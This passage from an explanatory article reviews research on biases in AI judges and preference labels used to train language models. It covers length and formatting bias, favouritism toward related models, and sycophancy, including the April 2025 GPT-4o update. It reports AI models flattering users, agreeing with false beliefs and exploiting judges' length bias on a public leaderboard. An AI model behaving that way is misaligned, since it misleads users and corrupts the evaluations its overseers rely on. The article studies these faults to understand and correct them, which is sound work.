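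Some of the differences were about refusals. When a request was inappropriate or harmful, fulfilling it instead of refusing helped an answer about six percentage points less with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than with people. When a request was only potentially sensitive, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about four points less favourable to answering than people were, while the other two judges were closer to people.

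All three judges also favoured concrete answers that focused on structures, traditions and measurable processes, while people leaned toward answers that left room for flexibility and uncertainty. The judges were at least seven points less favourable than people to answers that framed a situation as a challenge or a chance for personal growth rather than in terms of emotions and empathy.

These two groups of disagreements call for different responses. A developer may well want a model to refuse harmful requests more often than the average rater would like, and can treat the judges' strictness as a matter of policy. It is much harder to justify training a student model to give people measurable steps when they would rather hear that there are several good approaches.

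These effects are fairly small next to a disagreement rate of 30%. The features also predicted the judges' choices only modestly. Given one pair where the judge picked answer A and one where it picked B, predictions based on the features correctly identified which was which about 61% to 66% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Much of the disagreement could be noise or come from features the method missed.

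In the researchers' comparison of GPT-5.1 with Reddit users on legal and academic advice, agreement was only about 30%. On legal questions, GPT-5.1 strongly disfavoured answers that pointed to outside resources, while Reddit users tended to rate them highly. GPT-5.1 was also about 16 points more favourable than Reddit users to answers that clarified the facts or explained formal processes instead of suggesting steps like a lawsuit or surveillance equipment.

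An agreement of 30% is strange because it is well below the 50% expected from coin flips. With balanced choices, it corresponds to a kappa of −0.4, and reversing every one of GPT-5.1's choices would give 70% agreement with Reddit users. Reddit users might really have such different tastes, but a mix-up over which answer counted as preferred would also turn 70% agreement into 30%, and the paper doesn't explain the figure. If that happened, the directions of the Reddit findings would be reversed too, including the contrast between short, informal answers and long, formal ones that underlies the email example. The results on refusals and concreteness don't have this problem, since they come from the general data, where agreement was about 70%.

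## Do AI teachers favour longer and more formatted answers than people do?

AI judges often pick the longer of two answers, but so do people. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with trained annotators on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Counting a tie as half, the judges chose the longer answer 64.9% of the time and the annotators chose it 60.2% of the time. A teacher with exactly the annotators' taste would also have picked the longer answer on most pairs, so only the 4.7-point difference reflects a stronger preference for length than people have.

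A developer who wants to correct an AI teacher's preference for length should remove only the part that exceeds people's own preference. Suppose some extra length adds 0.3 to the log-odds that people prefer an answer (the scale of the reward gaps in the Bradley-Terry formula) and 0.5 to the log-odds that the teacher does. Removing the teacher's whole preference for length would make it value length 0.3 less than people do, which is a bigger error than the original excess of 0.2. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, give the same warning about any feature that people and AI judges both value.

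### Separating length from quality

Long answers often contain more useful information, so a judge that picks them may be responding to the content. Regression is the usual way to separate the two, and the best-known case is AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline's answers. The model's score is its win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted this formula to the judge's choices:

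P(judge prefers the model's answer) = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

The model term is the general advantage of the model over the baseline, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. The length term is

φ × tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of that difference)

The tanh function levels off, so once one answer is much longer than the other, further length has almost no effect. If a model tends to win when its answer is longer, the fit attributes those wins to φ. Setting the length term to zero and averaging the resulting probabilities gives the corrected win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

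They tested the correction by asking GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the baseline, for shorter or more detailed answers.

| Request to GPT-4 Turbo | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be as concise as possible | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| No request about length | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Give as much detail as possible | 64.3% | 51.6% |

Asking for detail raised the raw win rate by 14.3 points, but the correction removed nearly all of that gain. The concise answers still lost more often than they won, perhaps because they left out content the judge favoured.

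The correction can fail when length and quality change together. The researchers cut most of a set of GPT-4 answers to a few characters and left intact only the good ones that were about as long as the baseline's. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to short length and raised it to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of the length coefficient φ lowered this to 12.2%.

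The formula uses no human labels, and setting the length term to zero also removes any preference for length that people share with the judge. Even so, the correction brought the benchmark's ranking of 38 models closer to the human ranking on Chatbot Arena, raising the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07, so the improvement could be chance). AlpacaEval originally left length uncorrected because people had shown a bias similar to the judge's. Dubois and colleagues suggest the correction helped because, once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models could exploit the judge's bias in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places after the correction.

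### What did the early studies find?

In 2023 Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, compared GPT-4 with the human labels in HH-RLHF. People there leaned towards longer answers too. When they had chosen the longer answer, GPT-4 usually agreed, but when they had chosen the shorter one, it often still picked the longer. The researchers measured the bias as

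error rate when people chose the shorter answer − error rate when people chose the longer answer

A positive value is supposed to mean that the judge favours length more than people do. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

A judge can get a positive value even if it favours longer answers no more than people do. Suppose people and the judge each pick the longer answer on 60% of pairs, but their choices are otherwise unrelated. The judge then disagrees with people 60% of the time when they choose the shorter answer and 40% of the time when they choose the longer one, so the measure is 0.2. Wu found that HH-RLHF labels are noisy, so part of GPT-4's 0.328 may have come from noise. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) still defines length bias as the same difference.

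Human labels can also teach a student to write longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained small models with RLHF on three datasets and measured how much of the rise in reward came from longer answers. They sorted answers into groups of similar length and compared rewards before and after training within each group. Gains within groups made up 53% of the total on technical questions labelled by upvotes and 27% on conversations with synthetic labels. They made up only 2% on WebGPT, a set of questions with human labels, so nearly all the gain there came from longer answers.

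Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting student beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. On the conversations, it won 64%, against 63% for ordinary RLHF. AI judges standing in for people made these comparisons, so they may have had a length bias too. But length alone doesn't explain the results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on the conversations. They think the KL penalty kept the student from padding its answers with repetition, so it learned to be more descriptive.

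### Do judges now value length less than people?

Maia Polo and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Their model gives each answer, or pair of answers, a hidden score for human preference and assumes that

judge's score = β × human score + γ × feature

γ is positive when the judge values the feature more than people do and negative when it values the feature less. The model was fitted for six judges on 5,000 single-question comparisons from Chatbot Arena and on BigGen Bench, where people and judges score individual answers against a detailed rubric.

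| Feature | γ on Chatbot Arena | γ on BigGen Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.54 to −2.05 | −0.39 to −0.83 |
| Creativity and engagement | −0.32 to −1.27 | +0.02 to +0.09 (not significant) |
| Bold text | +0.25 to +0.77 | −0.08 to +0.01 (not significant) |

Each coefficient is for a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4.1 had the length coefficient closest to zero, at −0.54. If people were evenly split between two answers and one was a standard deviation longer, GPT-4.1 would choose the longer one about 37% of the time, ignoring ties. GPT-4 Turbo, the AlpacaEval judge, had a coefficient of −0.90. It seems to favour length more than people do on AlpacaEval but less than they do on Chatbot Arena.

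The researchers attribute the conflict to method, since they compared individual answers while AlpacaEval ranks whole models. The prompt may also have contributed for the three open judges, which were instructed to consider whether answers were concise. The GPT judges had no such instruction, but their coefficients were negative too.

Noise may be a larger part of the explanation. Maia Polo and colleagues fit their model by predicting people's choices from the judge's score and the features. A negative γ for length means that, among pairs with the same judge's score, people lean towards the longer answer. But that can happen even when people and the judge have identical tastes. If the judge's score is only a noisy guide to what people like, length still helps to predict their choices, and the leftover effect appears in the model as the judge undervaluing length. Saito and colleagues work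 in the other direction, starting from people's choices and looking for an extra preference for length in the judge, so with enough noise both analyses will find one.

The sizes of the coefficients are also hard to compare between judges, because the statistical model in effect divides a feature's weight in predicting people's choices by the weight of the judge's score. A judge whose score gets little weight therefore has large coefficients for every feature. GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller model than GPT-4.1, has coefficients three to four times as large for length, creativity and bold text, so its length coefficient of −2.05 isn't good evidence of an unusually strong bias against long answers.

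The result for bold text is more convincing. If people like bold text at all, noise would push its coefficient down, but all six coefficients were positive. Judges on Chatbot Arena therefore probably favour bold text more than people do, unless people there dislike it. Maia Polo and colleagues didn't vary the formatting themselves, so the coefficients could also reflect some other property of answers that contain bold text.

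### Does formatting sway judges when the content is the same?

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested this more directly with pairs of answers that had the same content, one in plain prose and the other in markdown with headings, bullet points and bold text. Two people, one of them the author, compared 30 of the pairs and chose the markdown version 57% of the time.

| Who compared the 30 pairs | Chose markdown |
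|---|---|
| Two people | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 53% |

The human figure comes from a tiny sample. The paper gives it a margin of error of about 13 points either way, but that treats the 60 verdicts as independent when they cover only 30 pairs. Counting each pair once would widen the margin to about 18 points, so the true human rate could be as high as 75%. Both Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4 would still be above that, but Llama wouldn't. The two annotators agreed on only 53% of the pairs, which suggests that they had little preference where the judges had a strong one.

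On a larger set of 50 pairs, the models' preference for markdown was strongest on maths and factual questions, where headings and lists may help. It was much weaker on creative writing, where Claude Sonnet 4 had none. Soumik doesn't break down the human choices by topic, so people might also prefer markdown for maths answers.

The same study measured length bias with 50 pairs in which one answer was mostly a padded version of the other. Llama and both Gemini models favoured the longer answer, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned slightly towards the shorter. The test had no human choices for comparison. The judges' preferences also depended on the prompt. When Soumik told them to reason step by step before choosing, Claude's preference for markdown fell from 0.68 to 0.49, on a scale where 0 is neutral and 1 means always choosing markdown. But on the same scale, GPT-4o's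 preference for longer answers rose from −0.04 to +0.26, and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. A developer who used this prompt to reduce a format bias could introduce a length bias.

### Has the bias shrunk, changed sign or moved?

For stronger judges, the excess preference for length now seems fairly small. Mikhailov and colleagues measured it at 2.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5, compared with 11.3 for the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini. Norman and colleagues studied 21 judges and found length correlations below 0.011. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about code, answer length explained about 3% of the variation in the gap between AI and human scores. None of these studies repeats the 2023 measurements on the same pairs, so the size of the decline is unknown.

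Mikhailov and colleagues found that, on overall quality, the judges' excess preference for longer answers averaged 3.2 points. It was about zero when the answers were similar in length, but 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. Much of the average excess seems to come from ties. Annotators called about one pair in eight a tie, and when judges picked a winner in these pairs, they chose the longer answer about 70% of the time. If they broke every tie this way, that would account for roughly 2.5 of the 3.2 points.

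There is less evidence on formatting than on length, and it is newer, but results from Chatbot Arena and the markdown test both suggest that AI judges favour formatting more than people do. These results don't show that the bias shifted from length to formatting. Dubois and colleagues already listed a preference for answers with lists among the known biases in 2024, and nobody seems to have tracked both biases against human choices over time.

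Whether judges favour longer answers more or less than people do depends heavily on the dataset, partly because people's preferences vary. Mikhailov and colleagues' annotators chose the longer answer 53% of the time in Norwegian and 77% in Hindi, while the judges chose it 62% and 74% of the time, so the judges favoured length more than people did in Norwegian and slightly less in Hindi. Noise also contributes, since a judge that chooses partly at random will pick the longer answer closer to half the time. Excluding the three judges that most often failed to give a valid verdict changed the Hindi gap between judges and people from −2.8 points to +0.4.

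GPT-5 chose the longer answer 4.4 percentage points less often than people did in English, but 12.4 points more often in Spanish. These figures are rough because each pair had only one annotator, and there were only 86 Spanish pairs. The comparisons also can't separate the effect of length from that of content. If the gaps are real, a student model trained on GPT-5's labels could learn to write English answers that are shorter than people prefer and Spanish answers that are longer.

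## Do human or AI labels teach a model to agree with the user?

A user with flu asks a chatbot how many days of antibiotics they need. The chatbot could answer "five days" or explain that antibiotics don't work against viruses. Answering "five days" is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user when the situation calls for correction or qualification.

People's taste was the standard for length and formatting, so a teacher erred when it departed from that taste. It is a less safe standard for agreeing with the user, because raters and users may reward answers that match what they already believe. A teacher that follows a written standard of honesty could in principle do better, but it can also reward agreement, depending on what the developer tells it to value.

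### What did the first study of human labels find?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for a preference for agreement in 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. A regression on these features correctly predicted which answer people had preferred in 71.3% of pairs not used to fit it, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

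Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers. The analysis didn't separate users who were right from users who were wrong, so part of the preference for agreement may have been reasonable.

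The researchers also tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. It had learned from human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness, so we can't attribute its faults to the human labels alone. They used it for best-of-n selection, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. With n up to 32, this made the answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. During reinforcement learning, though, the model being trained repeated users' mistakes more often, and its feedback on a text depended more on whether the user liked the text. The model was already sycophantic when this training began, so earlier stages probably contributed.

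In another test, a model wrote persuasive answers that agreed with 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored these above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers to someone else's question and couldn't look anything up, so when they chose the sycophantic answer, it had probably persuaded them rather than flattered them.

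The reward model did better when Sharma and colleagues began the conversation with a request for truthful answers. This is one attraction of AI labels, since changing an AI labeler's instructions costs a developer far less than retraining thousands of human raters.

### When does training increase agreement?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the exact condition. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and divide the starting model's possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that don't. Because training with a KL penalty scales each answer's probability in proportion to exp(r/β), the optimal student agrees more often than the starting model if, and only if,

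average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers > average of exp(r/β) over correcting answers

Each average weights answers by how often the starting model gives them. When β is large, training changes the model only slightly, and the condition depends on whether agreeing answers have the higher average reward. When β is small, a few answers with very high rewards can determine the result.

Suppose the starting model recommends antibiotics to the flu patient 20% of the time and corrects the patient the other 80%. In one version of the example, raters prefer any answer that agrees with the patient to a correction 55% of the time, which gives agreement a reward advantage of 0.20.

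In another version, raters mostly prefer the correction, and agreeing answers win about 45% of comparisons. Nine in ten agreeing answers are clumsy and beat the correction 43% of the time, which corresponds to a reward 0.3 lower than the correction's. The other tenth are persuasive and win 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward 0.5 higher.

| | Agreement wins 55% of comparisons | Agreement wins 45%, but a few answers are persuasive |
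|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 20% |
| β = 1 | 23% | 17% |
| β = 0.2 | 41% | 26% |
| β = 0.1 | 65% | 79% |

The percentages in the table are how often the student agrees with the false belief. In the right-hand column, the same labels make the student more honest under gentle training and much more sycophantic under strong training. A developer who only checks that raters prefer corrections on average could miss this.

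Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a wrong guess at the answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on about 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-n selection then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. Optimising the reward should therefore have made the model more truthful on most of these prompts, but less truthful on a large minority.

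Their proposed correction is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief:

λ = β × ln(average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers / average of exp(r/β) over correcting answers)

If the formula gives a negative number, the penalty is zero. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.20 in the first version of the example and 0.27 in the second, and in both it brings agreement back to 20%. Among students that agree no more often than the starting model, the penalized student is the closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would produce, so the correction changes as little else as possible.

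The penalty keeps sycophancy from rising, but it doesn't remove the sycophancy the starting model already had. It also limits how often the student agrees, but not how persuasively. In the second version of the example, 10% of agreeing answers were persuasive before training. After training with the penalty at β = 0.1, more than 99% were, because the penalty lowers the reward for clumsy and persuasive agreement equally.

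Applying the penalty also requires knowing which beliefs are false and reliably detecting agreement, even when a student could gain reward by fooling the detector. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their correction, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy in best-of-n selection.

The paper also conjectures that the bias may come from raters judging answers to their own prompts. A rater who wrote the prompt may share the mistake in it, and will then prefer the answer that repeats it. If so, these raters' labels should produce more sycophantic models than labels from independent raters. The paper takes its analysis as support for feedback from rules or models, which could avoid inheriting raters' biases.

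### How much of the agreement was warranted?

Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026) built a grader that checks the user's claim as well as the answer. A language model first classifies the claim, for example as valid, invalid, contested, or a matter of personal experience that nobody else can verify. It then rates the answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader reports inappropriate agreement when an answer fails to challenge a claim that needed correcting. Its verdicts matched the majority vote of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples, and did about as well on 99 more that experts had labelled.

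The researchers applied the grader to three collections of human preferences: HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which gathered comparisons from people in five countries. The gap in the table below is the share of pairs where the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the share where it was less agreeable.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
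| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Gap, invalid moral claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreement weak and note that it is often largest where agreement was appropriate. Both findings count against the simple account that people teach models to flatter them.

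The preference for agreement looks weak mostly because of ties. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. A 55% preference was enough to move the flu example from 20% to 65%. The effect of training on these labels depends largely on whether the reward model learns to favour agreement only when the user is right or in general. The study analysed human labels without training a model on them, so it doesn't show which happens.

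The results conflict for invalid moral claims, such as a user's claim that it was fine to read a partner's messages because the partner had seemed distant. On claims that the grader classified as invalid, Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured the more validating answer, HH-RLHF raters slightly favoured it, and people in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less validating one.

Chatbot Arena's votes come from real users, so its figure fits the conjecture about people who judge answers to their own questions. But the three collections also differ in their instructions, the models that wrote the answers and the claims people made. The paper reports only groups with more than 100 examples. For a group near that minimum, the margin of error would be roughly 13 points for Chatbot Arena and 11 for Community Alignment. With that margin, the preference in Chatbot Arena would still hold, but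 the other two gaps could easily be zero.

People also favoured validation more when the user seemed closed to disagreement. Higher stakes had no consistent effect. Between low-stakes and high-stakes claims, the gap rose from 7.8% to 16.3% in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5% to 2.9% in HH-RLHF. A developer could use breakdowns like these to reweight a dataset before training, so that raters' preference for agreement counts less where users are wrong.

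### Can an AI teacher reward agreement too?

The same researchers also trained students on AI feedback. They selected 20 values, from a set of 3,602 drawn from real conversations with AI models, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. These included supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus wrote two rubrics for each value, one stressing the value and one stressing its opposite.

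The request for rubrics did not mention sycophancy, but some of the rubrics rewarded it. The supportiveness rubric gave credit to answers that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric gave credit to answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

Each rubric then guided a teacher that scored answers from Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, over 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The trained students answered more than 3,000 test messages, which another model had written to invite unwarranted agreement.

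| Teacher's rubric | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Stresses the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Stresses the opposite | 36.93% |

The difference between the top and bottom rows is small, at 2.95 percentage points, but for all 20 values the rubric that stressed the value produced more inappropriate agreement than its opposite. Supportiveness had the largest effect, at almost six points. The average difference was 0.34 points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250 and 1.66 after 500, and it was still growing when training stopped. About two points of the final 2.95 come from the rubrics that stressed the values, and the rest comes from their opposites, which lowered agreement below the neutral level.

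Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the values to produce this effect. When they tried 20 values at random, some raised inappropriate agreement and others lowered it. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can teach sycophancy, but not how often this happens in practice. It also used only one small model and no student trained on human labels, so it can't show whether human or AI teachers cause more sycophancy.

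Still, a developer might well put the selected values in a constitution. One of Bai and colleagues' principles, for example, calls for a friendly person's reply, and a teacher could take "friendly" to mean uncritical. A developer who reads the rubric before training can at least delete a line about avoiding corrections.

Some sycophancy appears only after training, when a model is given information about its user. In a separate experiment with 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message. This raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, more than twice the difference between the rubrics. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Preference labels collected without such profiles would probably not reflect this effect.

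### Do users prefer to be agreed with?

Developers can train a model on ratings from the users it answers, as well as from outside raters. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied how often models affirm users' actions and how people respond.

The researchers report that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, meaning 49 percentage points. For ordinary requests for advice, people affirmed the action 39% of the time, and the paper's chart labels the models' figure of 48 as the difference from that baseline, so the models' rate was about 87%. A relative increase of 48% would make the rate only 58%. The Decoder, a technology news site, reads the chart the same way and puts individual models between 38 and 55 points above people.

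The other two sets of prompts had no human affirmation to compare with. One contained only Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, which fixed the human rate at 0%, and the models affirmed 51%. The other described harmful or dishonest actions, and the models affirmed 47%. The 49 is probably the rounded average of 48, 51 and 47, which is 48.7.

These rates leave out answers that took no clear side. For a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 answers to requests for advice explicitly approved or disapproved, so 87% is the rate among a minority of answers. The human baseline is also unusual. It came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, according to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, and these writers may be blunter than most people.

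Three experiments with 2,405 participants measured the effects on users. In one, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to affirm what the person had done or to disapprove. People who got the affirming version rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the other two experiments, participants imagined being the person in a dispute whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The effects were larger, with people feeling 62% and 43% more in the right.

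Participants nevertheless rated the affirming answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on these ratings would reward answers that made people less willing to apologise. As with the television shoppers, an immediate rating is weak evidence of how the advice turns out. But the live conversations concerned real disputes that nobody else had judged, so some participants may have been right and deserved the support.

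In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), by contrast, participants found a more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. There was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. The 1,500 participants made decisions in 30 kinds of task, such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. Each person said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot first. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the person's leaning, and the version told to be more sycophantic was 59 points more likely.

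The two studies compare different things. Cheng and colleagues compared an affirming chatbot with a disapproving one and included no neutral version. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a mildly sycophantic chatbot with a very sycophantic one. Users may well prefer some validation to criticism and still dislike constant flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of sycophancy users like best. The subject probably matters too, since people's self-image is more at stake in a quarrel with a friend than in a stock-market forecast.

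If that is right, training on user ratings would push a model toward today's level of agreement but not far beyond it. That level may do less harm than the *Science* results suggest. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected talking to the chatbot to push people further toward their initial leanings. Instead, the ordinary chatbot moved people away from those leanings on average and made them more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. It seems to have given them enough useful information to outweigh its one-sidedness. The more sycophantic version moved people away from their leanings less, but it didn't leave them more extreme than deciding alone did.

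### What happened with GPT-4o?

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model much more sycophantic than usual. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to reduce the damage, and started restoring the previous version the next day.

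In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

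Adding a second signal to the reward can teach a model to agree with the user. Suppose the primary signal scores a correction 0.3 above an agreeing answer, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the agreeing answer 0.5 above the correction. If the developer takes a weighted average, the agreeing answer gets the higher reward once the user ratings have more than 37.5% of the weight. Below that, the combined reward still favours the correction, so the ratings can look harmless in a trial that gives them little weight.

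OpenAI didn't publish its weights or say whether the primary signal came from people or a model, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial alone, so the thumbs data may not have been the main cause. They are still a plausible cause because a thumbs-up usually comes from the person who asked the question, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement produces the most sycophantic rewards.

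OpenAI's checks before release had the same weakness as the new reward. In A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare the results, people seemed to like the update. This appears to conflict with the finding that users don't want extra sycophancy, although they may have liked other things about the new version. The automated tests also had good results, but none of the ones used to approve releases measured sycophancy.

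Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to holding back a model over testers' doubts, even when the A/B results are good.

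## Do AI teachers favour answers from related models?

An AI judge can favour an answer because of which model wrote it, even when it isn't told the model's name. In self-preference, the judge favours its own answers more than their quality deserves. Family preference is the same bias towards answers from related models, such as one GPT model favouring another. Preference leakage is the same bias towards student models trained on answers written by the judge or a relative. All three biases are hard to measure, because they depend on how much support the answers deserve.

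The effect of this bias on training depends on where the answers come from. Some developers have a teacher compare answers from many models, so a teacher that favours related models will push the student to write like them. When both answers come from the student, neither is more closely related to the teacher, though one may still read more like the teacher's writing. The bias can also distort the final test if the judge comes from the teacher's family, because the student's scores may then show an improvement that people wouldn't see.

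### What if the judge's own answers are better?

A strong model may pick its own answers because they are better. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) write the probability that a judge picks its own answer as σ(δ + b), where δ is the true difference in quality and b is the judge's bias. An impartial judge (b = 0) whose answers are better by δ = 1 picks its own 73% of the time, while a biased judge (b = 0.3) whose answers are no better than its rival's does so 57% of the time. From these percentages alone, the impartial judge would look more biased.

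Chen and colleagues therefore take the rate at which a model picks its own answers and subtract the rate at which three other strong models pick them. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time, while Llama picked Qwen's 50.0% of the time. That gap alone would suggest a slight bias in Qwen, but the three outside models picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen seems to have slightly underrated them.

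### Comparing judges on the same answers

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured family preference without a true score for each answer. They used four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from all six pairs of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No judge saw its own answers, so the study measures family preference rather than self-preference.

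An answer scored 1 if a judge picked it in both orders, 0 if the judge rejected it in both, and 0.5 if the judge's choice changed with the order. A judge's support for a family is the average score of that family's answers.

The obvious test is to compare the support that one judge gives to different model families. By this test, the Qwen judge is heavily biased towards its own family and the Yi judge isn't biased. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 and the other families' answers 0.460 on average. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the others 0.501.

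But the judges as a group rated Qwen's answers the best and Yi's the worst. The support a judge gives a family can be written as

support = 0.5 + family quality + judge–family effect

Family quality is how well a family's answers do with all the judges. The judge–family effect is what a particular judge adds for a particular family. In a table with a row for each judge and a column for each family, comparing cells along a row gives a difference of 4/3 × (family quality + judge–family effect), because the families differ in quality. Comparing cells down a column changes only the judge, so family quality cancels and leaves 4/3 × the judge–family effect.

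| | Qwen | Yi |
|---|---|---|
| Support from its own family's judge | 0.620 | 0.497 |
| Average support that judge gave other families | 0.460 | 0.501 |
| Difference along the row | +0.160 | −0.004 |
| Average support from the other three judges | 0.544 | 0.421 |
| Difference down the column | +0.076 | +0.076 |

After correcting for answer quality, the differences for the Qwen and Yi judges are identical. Qwen's good answers had made its judge look more biased than it was, and Yi's weak answers had made its judge look less biased. Gemma had the largest lift, at 8.4 percentage points, and Llama had the smallest, at 3.4. The average was 6.7 points. It might have been higher with more consistent judges, since 55% of verdicts changed with the order of the answers and counted as ties.

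The column comparison also has a weakness, because a judge that favours one family lowers its support for the others. Suppose the Gemma, Qwen and Yi judges each add six points to their own family's support, and the Llama judge is impartial. Llama's answers face the favoured family in a third of each biased judge's comparisons, so they lose about two points with those judges. The impartial Llama judge then appears to give Llama a two-point lift. The 95% interval for Llama's measured lift runs from 0.7 to 6.0 points, which includes two, so the Llama judge may have little or no family preference. The other three lifts are too large to explain this way.

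Awuni and colleagues also checked their result against human judgement. Two researchers in language processing compared answers without knowing which models had written them, and agreed on 266 of 400 pairs. On the 248 of these that could be matched to all four judges, being related to the model that wrote an answer raised a judge's log-odds of supporting it by 0.370. Controlling for the human verdict didn't shrink this effect, which became 0.382.

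This check was almost certain to pass because all four judges saw the same pairs. A human verdict for Qwen over Yi therefore counts equally for the Qwen judge and the Yi judge, and cancels out just as family quality does. A harder test would be to see whether people side with the related judge or the unrelated ones when the judges disagree. If people sided with the related judge, it might be detecting real merits that the others miss.

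### Why would a judge favour its relatives?

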